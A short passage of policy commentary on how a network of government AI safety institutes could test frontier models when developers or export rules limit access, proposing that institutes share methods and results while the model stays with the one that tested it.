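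But a network of ten institutes can see no more of a model than a single institute can if none of them has access to it. If the White House again asked American companies to keep a model from foreigners, the whole network would lose access at once. A developer may also trust AISI with an unreleased model and its safeguards but refuse to let it share that information with nine other governments, any of which could leak it. The institutes could reduce this risk by sharing their methods and conclusions and leaving the model with whichever institute tested it. The other nine would then have to trust the result, which they would probably do more readily if they had helped design the test.
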